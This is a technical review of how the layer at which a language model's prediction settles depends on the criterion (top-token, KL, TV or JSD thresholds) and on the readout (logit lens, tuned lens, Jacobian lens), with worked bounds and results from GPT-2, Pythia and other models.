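The first crossing under KL is also sensitive to the threshold. It falls on layer 3 only if the threshold is between 0.099 and 0.109 nats. A slightly higher threshold would move it to layer 2, and a slightly lower one to layer 5. Lasting settling stays at layer 5 for any threshold from 0.05 to 0.6, because the large divergence at layer 4 rules out that layer and all earlier ones. If KL instead fell smoothly towards zero, both criteria would give the same layer, and that layer would depend on the threshold.

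The criteria can disagree by the full depth of a model even if the ranking of tokens never changes. Suppose the first 35 layers of a 36-layer model all give the layer 5 distribution above. The prediction then settles at layer 1 under the top-token, full-order and 0.1-nat KL criteria, but at layer 36 under the 0.02-nat KL criterion.

A milder version of this may occur in Llama-3.1-8B. About two thirds of the top tokens in Hu's runs settled before the last quarter of the layers, whereas the typical distribution in *Surrogate Fidelity* came within 0.1 nats of the final one only in the last three layers. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough.

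### When a small distance guarantees the same top token

If a layer's distribution is close enough to the final one, both must have the same top token. How close is enough depends on the margin. Let w be the final top token and δ its margin. The argument takes three steps:

1. A token's probability can't differ by more than TV between the two distributions, since whatever one token loses, the others gain.
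2. So q(w) is at least p(w) − TV, and q(v) is at most p(v) + TV for any other token v.
3. Since p(v) is at most p(w) − δ, the lead of w over v at the layer is at least δ − 2 · TV.

If TV is less than δ/2, this lead is positive and w ranks first at the layer too. Felicio (2026) proves the contrapositive in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, showing that if the top token changes, TV must be at least half the margin.

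In the example, the margin is 0.20, so TV has to be below 0.10. None of the first five layers meets this condition, although A leads at three of them. The limit can't be raised, because moving 0.10 from A to B produces a tie at (0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05).

However, the proof also works with p and q swapped, so one can use the layer's own margin instead. *Fast-dLLM++* (2026) does this for a related problem in language models that fill in several tokens at once, measuring the gap in an approximate distribution. At layer 5, A leads by 0.42, and half of that (0.21) is more than the TV of 0.12. At layer 4, A leads by 0.85, and half of that (0.425) is just above the TV of 0.40. The larger of the two margins therefore guarantees agreement at both layers.

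When the final margin is zero, no distance above zero can guarantee agreement. Felicio ran models in a 16-bit number format that rounds logits coarsely, and the two leading tokens were exactly tied at between 0.15% and 6.2% of greedy steps, with a median of 1.2%. At these positions, the "final top token" depends on how the software breaks ties.

### From KL divergence to the top token

Pinsker's inequality extends the guarantee to KL divergence. With KL in nats,

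TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If KL is below δ²/2, then TV is below δ/2 and the top tokens agree. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each distribution and their average gives TV ≤ √(2 · JSD), with JSD in nats, so a JSD below δ²/8 nats also guarantees that the top tokens agree.

| Final margin | KL that guarantees agreement (nats) | JSD that guarantees agreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 0.00005 | below 0.00002 |
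| 0.2 | below 0.02 | below 0.007 |
| 0.5 | below 0.125 | below 0.045 |
| 0.9 | below 0.405 | below 0.146 |

Halving the final margin divides the permitted divergence by four, so a fixed threshold protects some predictions much better than others. A KL threshold of 0.1 nats guarantees the right top token only if the final margin is above 0.447. With a margin of 0.20, layer 3 passes that threshold even though its top token is wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 prevents this, but it moves the settling layer to layer 6, two layers after A permanently becomes the top token.

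Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight for small margins. The tie closest to the example's final distribution is (0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05), with a KL of 0.0253 nats. Any layer with a lower KL must rank A first, so the exact limit is only slightly higher than the 0.02 given by the inequality.

For KL(q ‖ p), the direction Hu uses, *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a sharper limit, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest final probabilities:

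−ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² )

This formula gives 0.0257 nats in the example. It improves on Pinsker's bound more when the prediction is confident. With final probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it gives 0.83 nats, about twice Pinsker's 0.405. The exact limit for KL(p ‖ q) with the same probabilities is 0.49 nats.

By contrast, a JSD threshold of 0.5 bits doesn't guarantee that a layer's top prediction matches the final one, however large the final margin. A layer can meet the threshold with 70% of its probability on a rival, even when the final distribution puts all of its probability on A.

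### How often the top token changes in practice

Felicio also extends the margin argument to whole texts. Let F(h) be the share of positions with a margin below h. At every other position, the top token can change only if TV is at least h/2, and the share of positions with so large a TV can't exceed the mean TV divided by h/2. So

share of changed top tokens ≤ F(h) + 2 · (mean TV) / h

If 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2 and the mean total variation distance is 0.02, the top token can differ at no more than 10% + 20% = 30% of positions.

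That bound is usually far too pessimistic, at least for the models Felicio studied. The paper compares 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals on the same text. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 16% of the maximum the bound allows. It was close to the mean TV, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a mean TV of 0.03 went with changes at about 3% of positions.

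I wouldn't assume that the same ratio holds for intermediate layers. Felicio compared final outputs, and attributes the ratio to compression shifting the logits much like random noise. Reading an early layer with the logit lens leaves out all the later layers, which is a larger and less random change. Removing layers was also the only one of the study's nine kinds of perturbation that deviated significantly from the shared relationship between KL and changed top tokens, though only by about 5%.

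### Which criteria imply which

If every layer that meets one criterion also meets a second, the first criterion is stricter and can't settle before the second. This holds when both are dated by the first layer that meets them, or when both are dated by the layer from which they stay met. A stable full ranking of tokens therefore implies a stable top token, but the top token can be stable while the rest of the ranking still changes, as at layer 4.

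Top-1 agreement sets no upper limit on KL, because a layer can rank A first and still give B almost no probability. If it gives A 0.80, C 0.15, D 0.05 and B one in a million, KL is 3.5 nats. KL can be large even when the layer ranks all four tokens correctly. For example, the distribution (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0003, 0.0002) is 2.8 nats from the final one.

Conversely, the order is guaranteed if TV is less than half the smallest gap between neighbours in the final ranking, because the three-step argument applies to any pair of tokens. In the example, the gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, so TV must be below 0.05, which a KL below 0.005 nats ensures. In a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, most gaps are so small that this guarantee is useful only for the order of the first few candidates.

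A strict criterion can still be first met at an earlier layer than the one where a loose criterion is met for good. If layer 2 of the example were (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), all four tokens would be in their final order there, but B would still take the lead at layer 3, so the top token wouldn't settle until layer 4. A researcher who chooses a strict criterion to be cautious, but records only the first match, may report an earlier layer than someone who tracks only the top token and waits for it to stop changing.

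### Averages over many tokens

Papers usually report averages over thousands of tokens. A common approach is to average the divergence at each layer and find the layer where the resulting curve crosses a threshold. That layer can differ from the average of the layers at which individual tokens cross the threshold.

Consider four tokens in an eight-layer model, with a threshold of 0.1 nats. Three of them settle at layer 2 and the fourth at layer 8, so the mean settling layer is 3.5. The table shows two versions that differ only in the fourth token's divergence before it settles:

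| KL (nats) | Layer 1 | Layers 2 to 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three tokens | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth token, version 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Mean, version 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fourth token, version 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mean, version 2 | 3.1 | 0.075 | 0 |

The mean curve crosses the threshold at layer 8 in version 1 and at layer 2 in version 2, although each token settles at the same layer in both versions.

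The curve to plot instead is S_ℓ, the share of tokens that have settled by layer ℓ. The mean settling layer follows from it directly:

mean settling layer = 1 + Σ (1 − S_ℓ), summed over layers 1 to L − 1

In both versions this gives 1 + 1 + 6 · 0.25 = 3.5. If a paper reports only the share of tokens that match at each layer, the same sum gives a lower bound for the mean, because some tokens that match at one layer will stop matching at a later one.

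The shape of a mean curve can also be misleading. Hu found that the mean KL of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B fell gradually with depth, but this could happen whether individual predictions changed gradually or dropped suddenly at different layers. For example, if ten tokens each fall from 4 nats to 0 in one step, the first at layer 1, the second at layer 2 and so on, the mean falls steadily by 0.4 nats per layer. The band of one standard deviation around each mean in Hu's plot doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

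The height of Hu's curves also depends on how the study approximates KL. Hu kept the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and gave any missing token a probability of one in a billion. If a layer gives 0.1 to a token whose final probability is one in a million, and that token isn't in the final layer's top 256, the approximation raises its contribution to KL(q ‖ p) from 1.15 to 1.84 nats. The layer at which these averages cross a threshold would therefore depend partly on the approximation.

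Mean KL is also hard to compare between texts. A text of 100 tokens with a KL of 0.02 nats each has the same mean as one in which 98 tokens have a KL of 0 and two have a KL of 1 nat. In the first text, the top token might differ from the final one wherever the margin is below 0.2, while in the second it can differ at no more than two positions.

Felicio measures this concentration by dividing the mean of √KL by the square root of the mean KL. The ratio is 1 if all tokens have the same divergence, as in the first text, and 0.14 in the second. For the compressed models, the median ratio was 0.38 on grade-school mathematics, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence, and 0.75 on Wikipedia text.

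This affected comparisons between the compressed models. Felicio took pairs whose shares of changed top tokens differed by at least 10%. When both were measured on the same original model and text, the model with the lower mean KL had more changed tokens in only 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% when mean TV was used instead. A threshold on mean KL may therefore be stricter on prose than on mathematics, or the reverse, even if individual predictions settle in the same way.

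Averaging the settling layers themselves avoids these problems but can still hide the spread. If half the tokens in a 32-layer model settle at layer 4 and half at layer 28, the mean is 16. Stopping at layer 16 would give the final top token for every prediction that settled at layer 4, but perhaps for none of the others. If all the tokens had settled at layer 16, the mean would be the same, but stopping there would give the final top token for every prediction.

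The WikiLM counts of Geva and colleagues are close to this two-peaked case, with 29% of predictions settling in the first four of 16 layers and 46% in the last four. Wherever the predictions fall within those ranges, the mean settling layer must be between about 7.5 and 11.5, which is in the middle eight layers, where only a quarter of the predictions settled.

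## How far does the choice between logit lens and tuned lens move the settling layer?

The six-layer example used the same readout for every criterion, but the choice of readout also affects the settling layer. The final prediction usually appears at an earlier layer with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the difference averages about two layers but can range from zero to six, depending on how accurate the readout has to be. The difference is probably larger in models where the logit lens works poorly.

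### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens adds one step before the model's output step:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ form the *translator* for layer ℓ, and every layer has its own. Belrose and colleagues train each translator as follows:

1. Run text through the model and record the hidden state h_ℓ and the final distribution p at every position. The model's own weights stay frozen.
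2. Start with the identity matrix for A_ℓ and zero for b_ℓ. The tuned lens then gives the same predictions as the logit lens.
3. Decode the translated state with the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix.
4. Adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to lower the average KL(p ‖ q_ℓ), then repeat with more text.

Training the translators took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. A full set took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

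The translator is trained to match the model's own output, so training doesn't push it to learn facts that the model hasn't learned. The translator is also much smaller than a probe with a separate output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 entries, each translator has about 590,000 parameters, whereas a new matrix for the whole vocabulary would have 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new matrix took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

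The logit lens is equivalent to a tuned lens whose translator has A_ℓ set to the identity and b_ℓ set to zero. The best possible translator therefore can't have a higher mean KL than the logit lens on the training text. This limit applies only to the mean, so some individual predictions can settle later under the tuned lens.

For example, suppose the logit lens at layer 3 gives "the" a logit of 3, "river" 2 and "lake" 0, and the later layers lower "the" by 2 on average. A translator that corrects for this lowers "the" to 1, which puts "river" first. If the final token is "river", the tuned lens already predicts it at layer 3. But at some positions the later layers don't lower "the", and it remains the top prediction. There the logit lens is right at layer 3 and the tuned lens is wrong. The predictions that settle later under the tuned lens for this reason are probably mostly common words,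 which get high logits from the logit lens whatever the context.

### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

The logit lens ignores the updates from later layers. The average of these updates may be far from zero, and the network can come to rely on it as a fixed offset. Without that offset, the output step receives a kind of input it never normally gets. The tuned lens adds a constant back through its translator's bias term, b_ℓ.

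The second problem is that different layers can represent the same information differently. Belrose and colleagues examined this in Pythia 12B, an open model from EleutherAI, by computing each layer's covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the hidden state vary together. The matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and in many cases they changed sharply at the last layer. The matrix A_ℓ corrects for this drift.

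A few entries of the vector can also be far larger than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. The final normalisation divides by the vector's overall size, so a very large entry shrinks all the others. The logit lens may then give a flat or distorted distribution even if the remaining entries already favour the right token.

Belrose and colleagues tested how specific each translator is to its layer by applying it to the states of other layers. Between neighbouring layers, this usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The drop was larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and the drop), which supports the idea that drift is a large part of what the translators correct.

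Both lenses rely on each layer normalising its input and then adding its update to an otherwise unchanged running sum. Some older transformers normalise the sum itself after each update, which makes intermediate states harder to compare with the final one. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their evaluation for this reason.

### Bias and perplexity

The best-documented fault of the logit lens is that it favours some tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over all positions, for both the lens and the final layer, and comparing the two averages. An unbiased lens would match the final layer's averages even if its predictions at individual positions were poor.

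In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the logit lens's average prediction and the final layer's was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average final-layer predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens.

This has a direct consequence for settling layers. Averaging distributions over positions can only reduce the KL divergence between them, or leave it unchanged:

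KL(mean p ‖ mean q) ≤ mean KL(p ‖ q)

If the bias at a layer is 4 bits, the mean KL there is therefore at least 4 bits, or 2.8 nats, which is 28 times the 0.1-nat threshold used in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Under that threshold, the mean curve for GPT-Neo can't settle at any of these layers, however well the lens ranks the plausible candidates at each position.

The effect on top-1 agreement is clearest in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the logit lens often returns the input token in more than half of the layers. While the input token ranks first, the lens can match the final prediction only if that prediction is also the input token. So most predictions will appear to settle in the second half of the network, even if an affine readout could have recovered them in earlier layers.

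Belrose and colleagues also compared the two lenses by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a readout gives the true next token. Lower is better. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia family and in GPT-NeoX-20B, and its curves differed less between separately trained models.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the two lenses on GPT-Neo-2.7B, prompted with the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need". The logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. The logit lens used here was an improved version that also applies the model's last layer to the intermediate state. The tuned lens for GPT-Neo includes the last layer too, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those for Pythia or GPT-2, where the tuned lens leaves it out.

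### The shift in GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* has the most useful numbers for measuring the shift because it gives the accuracy of both lenses at every layer on the same 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The paper is from 2026, but it tests GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Accuracy here is the share of positions where the true next token ranks first, and L0 is the state after the first transformer layer.

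| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| L0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| L2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| L4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| L5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| L6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| L7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| L8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| L9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| L10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| L11 (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

To turn these curves into a layer number, one has to choose a level of accuracy and find the first layer that reaches it:

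| Accuracy required | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Shift in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | L5 | L0 | 5 |
| 8.8% | L6 | L0 | 6 |
| 10% | L6 | L2 | 4 |
| 15% | L7 | L5 | 2 |
| 20% | L8 | L7 | 1 |
| 29.3% (75% of the final accuracy) | L9 | L8 | 1 |
| 35% | L11 | L10 | 1 |
| 38% | L11 | L11 | 0 |

The tuned lens is more accurate than the logit lens by a nearly constant 6 to 8 percentage points from L0 to L8, but this advantage corresponds to more layers early on, where accuracy rises more slowly. Between L0 and L4, the tuned lens gains only 3.6 points in total, so a 6-point advantage corresponds to several layers. Between L7 and L9, both lenses gain at least 5 points per layer, so a similar advantage corresponds to only about one. A large shift in layers can therefore come from a flat accuracy curve as well as from a large difference between the lenses.

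The shift averages 1.9 layers, or 16% of the model's depth, over all accuracy requirements from 0 to 39.0%. This average is the sum of the accuracy differences between the two lenses at all layers, divided by the final accuracy. It also estimates how much earlier the average correct prediction settles, but only roughly, because some true tokens rank first at one layer and lower at a later one.

The lens makes a larger relative difference to the share of predictions that settle very late. Under the logit lens, accuracy rises by 9.5 points after L9, so at least 24% of the tokens that GPT-2 ultimately predicts correctly settle in the last two layers. Under the tuned lens, the minimum is 11%. Chen and colleagues' deep-thinking ratio also counts late-settling tokens, and they computed it only with the logit lens. A tuned lens could change the ratio considerably, although these percentages don't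 carry over because the ratio uses a different criterion.

The choice of lens also affects a criterion based on the steepest step, like the one in *The Hard Decision Layer*. Logit-lens accuracy rises most at L9, by 6.8 points. Tuned-lens accuracy rises most at L7, by 5.6 points, but it rises almost as much (5.5 points) between the embedding and L0, so a slightly different sample of text could move its steepest step from L7 to L0.

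The table scores the true next token instead of the model's final top token, which is an important limitation for dating predictions. GPT-2's final prediction is wrong at 61% of positions, and the table doesn't show when those predictions settle. They may be less confident on average, with smaller margins, so the shift could be quite different for them. A table of top-1 agreement with the final layer would cover every position.

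GPT-2 may also be a favourable case for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. An average shift of two layers out of twelve therefore shouldn't be used as a general correction.

### A circuit that appears six layers earlier

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a larger shift. Oskin trains a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters whose units are mostly either on or off, which makes them easier to interpret. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model continues with "worst". Oskin decodes what each layer adds to the hidden state. The logit lens shows nothing related to this answer before L9, but the tuned lens shows the feed-forward block at L3 already promoting "worst" and the one at L5 promoting "opposite".

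The tuned lens shows "worst" six layers earlier than the logit lens if the first appearance counts, but only two layers earlier if "worst" has to stay in the list. Under the tuned lens, it first appears at L3, as the last of the five tokens listed for the feed-forward block, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". It is missing from the feed-forward lists at L4 to L8 and appears at every layer from L9 onwards. Under the logit lens, it appears at L9, drops out at L10 and returns at L11. Oskin reports that "worst" reaches first place only between L9 and L11.

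Some of the earlier evidence also compares readings from different positions. All the logit-lens readings are from the last token of the prompt, but for the tuned lens Oskin uses whichever position is most relevant to the task. The L5 attention output that promotes "ever", "imaginable" and "possible" was read at one of these task-relevant positions, and a logit-lens reading there might have shown something too. The L3 and L5 feed-forward readings don't have this problem, since both are from the last token.

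This result also comes from a single, very famous prompt. When Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the same opening line, the tuned lens became very confident at early layers after "It was the best of times", which they take as a sign of memorisation. Less familiar text might show a smaller shift. Oskin reports more broadly that a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show at which layer predictions settle.

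### How the criterion changes the shift

The choice of lens should have the largest effect under a KL threshold, because the tuned lens is trained to minimise KL divergence. The tuned lens corrects both overall confidence and the order of the tokens, and a KL threshold is sensitive to both. Top-1 agreement improves only when the correction changes the top-ranked token.

Some comparisons are insensitive to much of what the tuned lens corrects. *Surrogate Fidelity* mainly measures the log-odds of an answer, which for a true-or-false question is the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". It uses the logit lens to track these log-odds through the layers and measures how strongly they correlate between pairs of open models. The correlation started low and rose from about halfway through the network. For pairs of unrelated words, the correlation fell with depth, so the rise seems to be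 specific to the task.

Suppose the logit lens at some layer always adds 2 to the log-odds of "true". Many individual answers would be wrong, but the correlation across questions would be unchanged, because adding a constant to every value doesn't affect a correlation. Multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't affect it either. A translator that corrected only these errors would make individual answers settle at earlier layers without changing the correlation curve. The curve would shift only if the tuned lens changed how the questions compare with one another.

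This may help explain why the logit lens gives such different results under two criteria in the same study. The correlation rises from the middle of the network, but the full distribution comes within 0.1 nats of the final one only in the last one to three layers. The sharp change in covariance that Belrose and colleagues often saw at the last layer could contribute to this late match. If so, a tuned lens would make the distributions match earlier in these models without changing the correlations much.

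A small difference in accuracy between lenses can look larger on tasks whose answers have several tokens. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and a readout gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 90% raises accuracy on the whole answer from 33% to 59%, a gain of 26 points instead of 10. The layer at which accuracy reaches a given score can also move by a different amount than it would for single tokens.

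In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) included multi-token answers of this kind in their test. They gave models ten worked examples of a task and let them generate up to five tokens, running only the first ℓ layers for each token. They scored the output's overlap with the correct answer, averaged the scores over 19 tasks, and repeated this at every depth with both lenses.

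### Grown and looped models

Kapl and colleagues use both lenses mainly because they compare three ways of building a model. A dense model trains all its layers from the start. A grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them during training, and the copies then develop separately. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once on each token. The dense reference models have 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters.

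If one type of model gives better answers from its middle layers under the logit lens, it might be solving the task earlier, or its middle-layer states might be closer in form to those of the last layer. The second explanation is plausible for looped models because the same weights process the states from the first and second passes, so those states may need to have a similar form. The tuned lens removes much of this difference by training a separate translator for each depth of each model. If the gap between the models stays the same under the tuned lens, a difference in form is unlikely to be the cause.

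Kapl and colleagues plot the readouts as curves and don't state how many layers the tuned lens shifts them. They describe both lenses as measures of how accessible a prediction is to a readout, and accessibility doesn't identify the layers that compute the prediction. They also check that their tuned-lens code reproduces the logit-lens results when every translator is set to the identity, which any study using translators could do.

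### Which predictions move

Switching lenses could move every prediction's settling layer by the same amount, which would change the average but not the order of the predictions. Belrose and colleagues have data on whether this happens. They used both lenses on Pythia 12B to compute the prediction depth (the layer from which the top answer no longer changes) for each question in 11 multiple-choice datasets. They compared this depth with how early in training the model had learned its answer, measured as the first of 143 saved versions of the model from which the answer stayed the same.

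The idea is that questions that take longer to learn should also need more layers, as Baldock and colleagues had found with image classifiers. The table shows the rank correlation between the two measures:

| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| QNLI | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| LogiQA | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.485 |
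| PiQA | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| SciQ | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| MNLI | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | 0.156 | 0.347 |

A rank correlation wouldn't change if the tuned lens moved all predictions by the same number of layers, so the differences in the table show that it moves some predictions further than others. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the relationship reverses under the logit lens, and the examples that Pythia learned late tend to settle early.

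The tuned lens has the higher correlation on 8 of the 11 datasets. That count alone is weak evidence, since a fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 11 tosses about 11% of the time. The mean correlation is 0.49 for the tuned lens and 0.32 for the logit lens, but most of that gap comes from QQP and QNLI. Without them, the means are 0.49 and 0.44. On six datasets, the correlations differ by less than 0.1, so for much of this benchmark the two lenses give a similar picture of which questions settle late.

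The higher correlations suggest that the tuned lens tracks difficulty better in some datasets, but they don't show whether the earlier settling layer is more accurate. The table also omits average depths, so it doesn't show how far the settling layer moved.

### The text and settings used to train the translator

Two studies that use "the tuned lens" may have different readouts, because the translator depends on its training. Kapl and colleagues follow the original recipe closely, with 250 steps and the same amount of text per step, but their initial learning rate is 0.1. Belrose and colleagues used 1.0, or 0.25 when they kept the model's last layer in the readout. Training starts from the logit lens, so an undertrained translator will still give similar results to it, and the measured shift in the settling layer will be too small. A simple check is to train for longer and see whether the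 settling layers keep moving.

The text used to train the tuned lens's translators could also affect the settling layer. Belrose and colleagues used held-out text from each model's original training data where they could. No such held-out set was public for GPT-2 and BLOOM, so they used the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. BLOOM is multilingual, so its translators may correct English predictions better than those in other languages. Differences in settling layer between languages could then reflect the translators' training text.

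Further training of the model seems to matter less. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of chat conversations, the LLaMA translators did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, their KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna translators.

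That penalty is small for someone who wants readable predictions, but it could matter for a strict threshold. English tokens average roughly four bytes, so 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits, or 0.8 nats, per token. A layer with that penalty can't have a mean KL below 0.1 nats under the borrowed translator, even if it would under a translator trained on the chat model.

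## Does a lens date the model's decision or its own ability to read it?

When the logit lens and the tuned lens give different settling layers for a prediction, either could be wrong. The logit lens may give a layer that is too late, because it misses an answer that isn't yet in a form the output step can use. The tuned lens's translator can learn to predict the later layers' output, so its settling layer may be too early. Both errors can affect the same token, so the true settling layer may lie between the two.

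To judge these objections, we define a model as having *decided* on a token once the remaining layers only convert that choice into a form the output step can use. This definition depends on what the layers do, but a lens measures only what someone can decode from the states between them.

### Is late settling only formatting?

The best evidence that the logit lens is late comes from Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained tuned lenses for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They treated each translator as the identity matrix plus a correction, and found the directions in which the correction was strongest. Early in the network these directions changed a lot from one layer to the next. They then stayed similar over most of the layers and changed more again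 near the end. Lombardo and colleagues split the network at the two transitions and measured how often each lens ranked the final token first:

| Part of the network | Average share of layers | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | rises to about 35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Late | 21% | keeps rising | 30–50% |

In the late layers, the updates become up to ten times as large and concentrate on fewer directions. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that these layers write the winning token into a form aligned with the unembedding matrix.

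In the middle part, the tuned lens comes to rank the final token first at about 56% of positions, and the logit lens at no more than about 10%. So at roughly 46% of positions or more, only the tuned lens ranks the token first. If the tuned lens is accurate at these positions, the logit lens dates their predictions late because of formatting. But the tuned lens also kept improving through the late part in all eight models. Formatting that an affine map can undo wouldn't cause this improvement, so some predictions probably do change in the last fifth of the layers.

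Formatting could also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. The late part has about the same number of layers in small and large Qwen2.5 models, and it grows only slowly with depth in OLMo2. If formatting always took the last eight layers, it would begin at 75% of the depth of a 32-layer model and 87.5% of the depth of a 64-layer one. The logit lens would then show the prediction settling at a later relative depth in the 64-layer model, even if the decision came halfway through both models.

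The size of the gap between the lenses is uncertain, partly because "the final token" could mean the model's top token or the next token in the text.

After the first layer, the tuned lens already ranked the model's final prediction first at 28–33% of positions according to the results section, or about 20% according to the introduction. Lombardo and colleagues take this to mean that the prediction is present but hidden. A simpler possible explanation is that many of these matches are bigram guesses, such as "York" after "New", rather than early decisions, because the state after one layer still consists largely of information about the current token. Training a tuned lens on the embedding, before any layer has run, would show how many of the matches come from the current token alone.

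### Can the tuned lens get ahead of the model?

The same problem can arise in deeper layers. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. At layer 10 the hidden state contains "Spain" and "the answer is a capital", but the model doesn't combine the two until layer 20. A translator could add 2 to the logit of every word associated with Spain and of every capital. "Madrid" would get 4 because it is in both groups, while "Spanish" and "Paris" would get 2 each. The tuned lens would therefore date the answer to layer 10, ten layers before the model computes it.

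The standard reply, that the translator is affine and learns only from the model's own output, helps but doesn't rule out the example. An affine map can't carry out a long computation, but the example only requires it to add two contributions. Training on the model's output discourages the translator from learning outside facts, but it also rewards the translator for predicting what the later layers will produce, which is the behaviour in question.

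The original paper on the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, makes this objection too. It calls the tuned lens's training objective "correlational rather than causal". It reports that on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the step. It also describes work by Hernandez and colleagues, who built a linear map that turns "Miles Davis" into "trumpet", so a linear map can complete at least some factual relations by itself.

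The affine limit matters more for some questions than for others. Suppose the answer is "yes" if two statements are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise. Neither statement favours an answer by itself, so the tuned lens can't find the answer by adding up their separate contributions. If it found the right answer at layer 10 on many such questions, the model would probably have combined the two statements by then. These questions would be a more informative test of the lens than facts with strong associations, such as capitals.

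### Can a prediction settle by getting worse?

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's early readings can be more accurate than the model's final output, which shouldn't happen if the translator always predicted that output. They gave models a classification task with worked examples that had the wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's accuracy was highest at an early layer and fell to chance at the last one. By the usual criteria, the prediction settles when the misleading examples come to determine it, although the earlier reading was more accurate.

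This doesn't fully answer the objection. The translators were trained on ordinary text, where misleading examples are rare. A translator that had learned what the later layers *usually* output would also give the correct label here and miss the effect of the wrong examples. The result could mean that the model first computes the right answer and then changes it, or that the translator incorrectly predicts the later layers' output before the model has computed it.

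Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, compared intermediate readings with a known truth. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters (for example, "F Q V F Q...") generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a letter at each step, so the researchers could calculate the true probability of every next letter.

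For most combinations of model and process, a tuned lens on intermediate states came closer to the true probabilities than the model's output did. The hidden states therefore contained information about the next letter that the output didn't fully reflect. A settling layer is defined by how close a reading is to the output, so a reading can count as unsettled even when it is more accurate than the output.

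We can't conclude that these models had a better prediction and then dropped it, because Balcells and colleagues trained their lenses on the true probabilities instead of the usual target, the model's output. The lenses could therefore have learned corrections that the model never makes. A lens trained this way on the last hidden state might also beat the output, which would mean that the information survived to the end and the output step failed to use it. The experiment with wrong examples is better evidence of a prediction getting worse, because its translators were never trained on the correct labels.

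### What the Jacobian lens measures

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the translator's training with a measurement of cause and effect. It asks how the final hidden state would change if someone slightly changed the state at layer ℓ. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which the method averages over many texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

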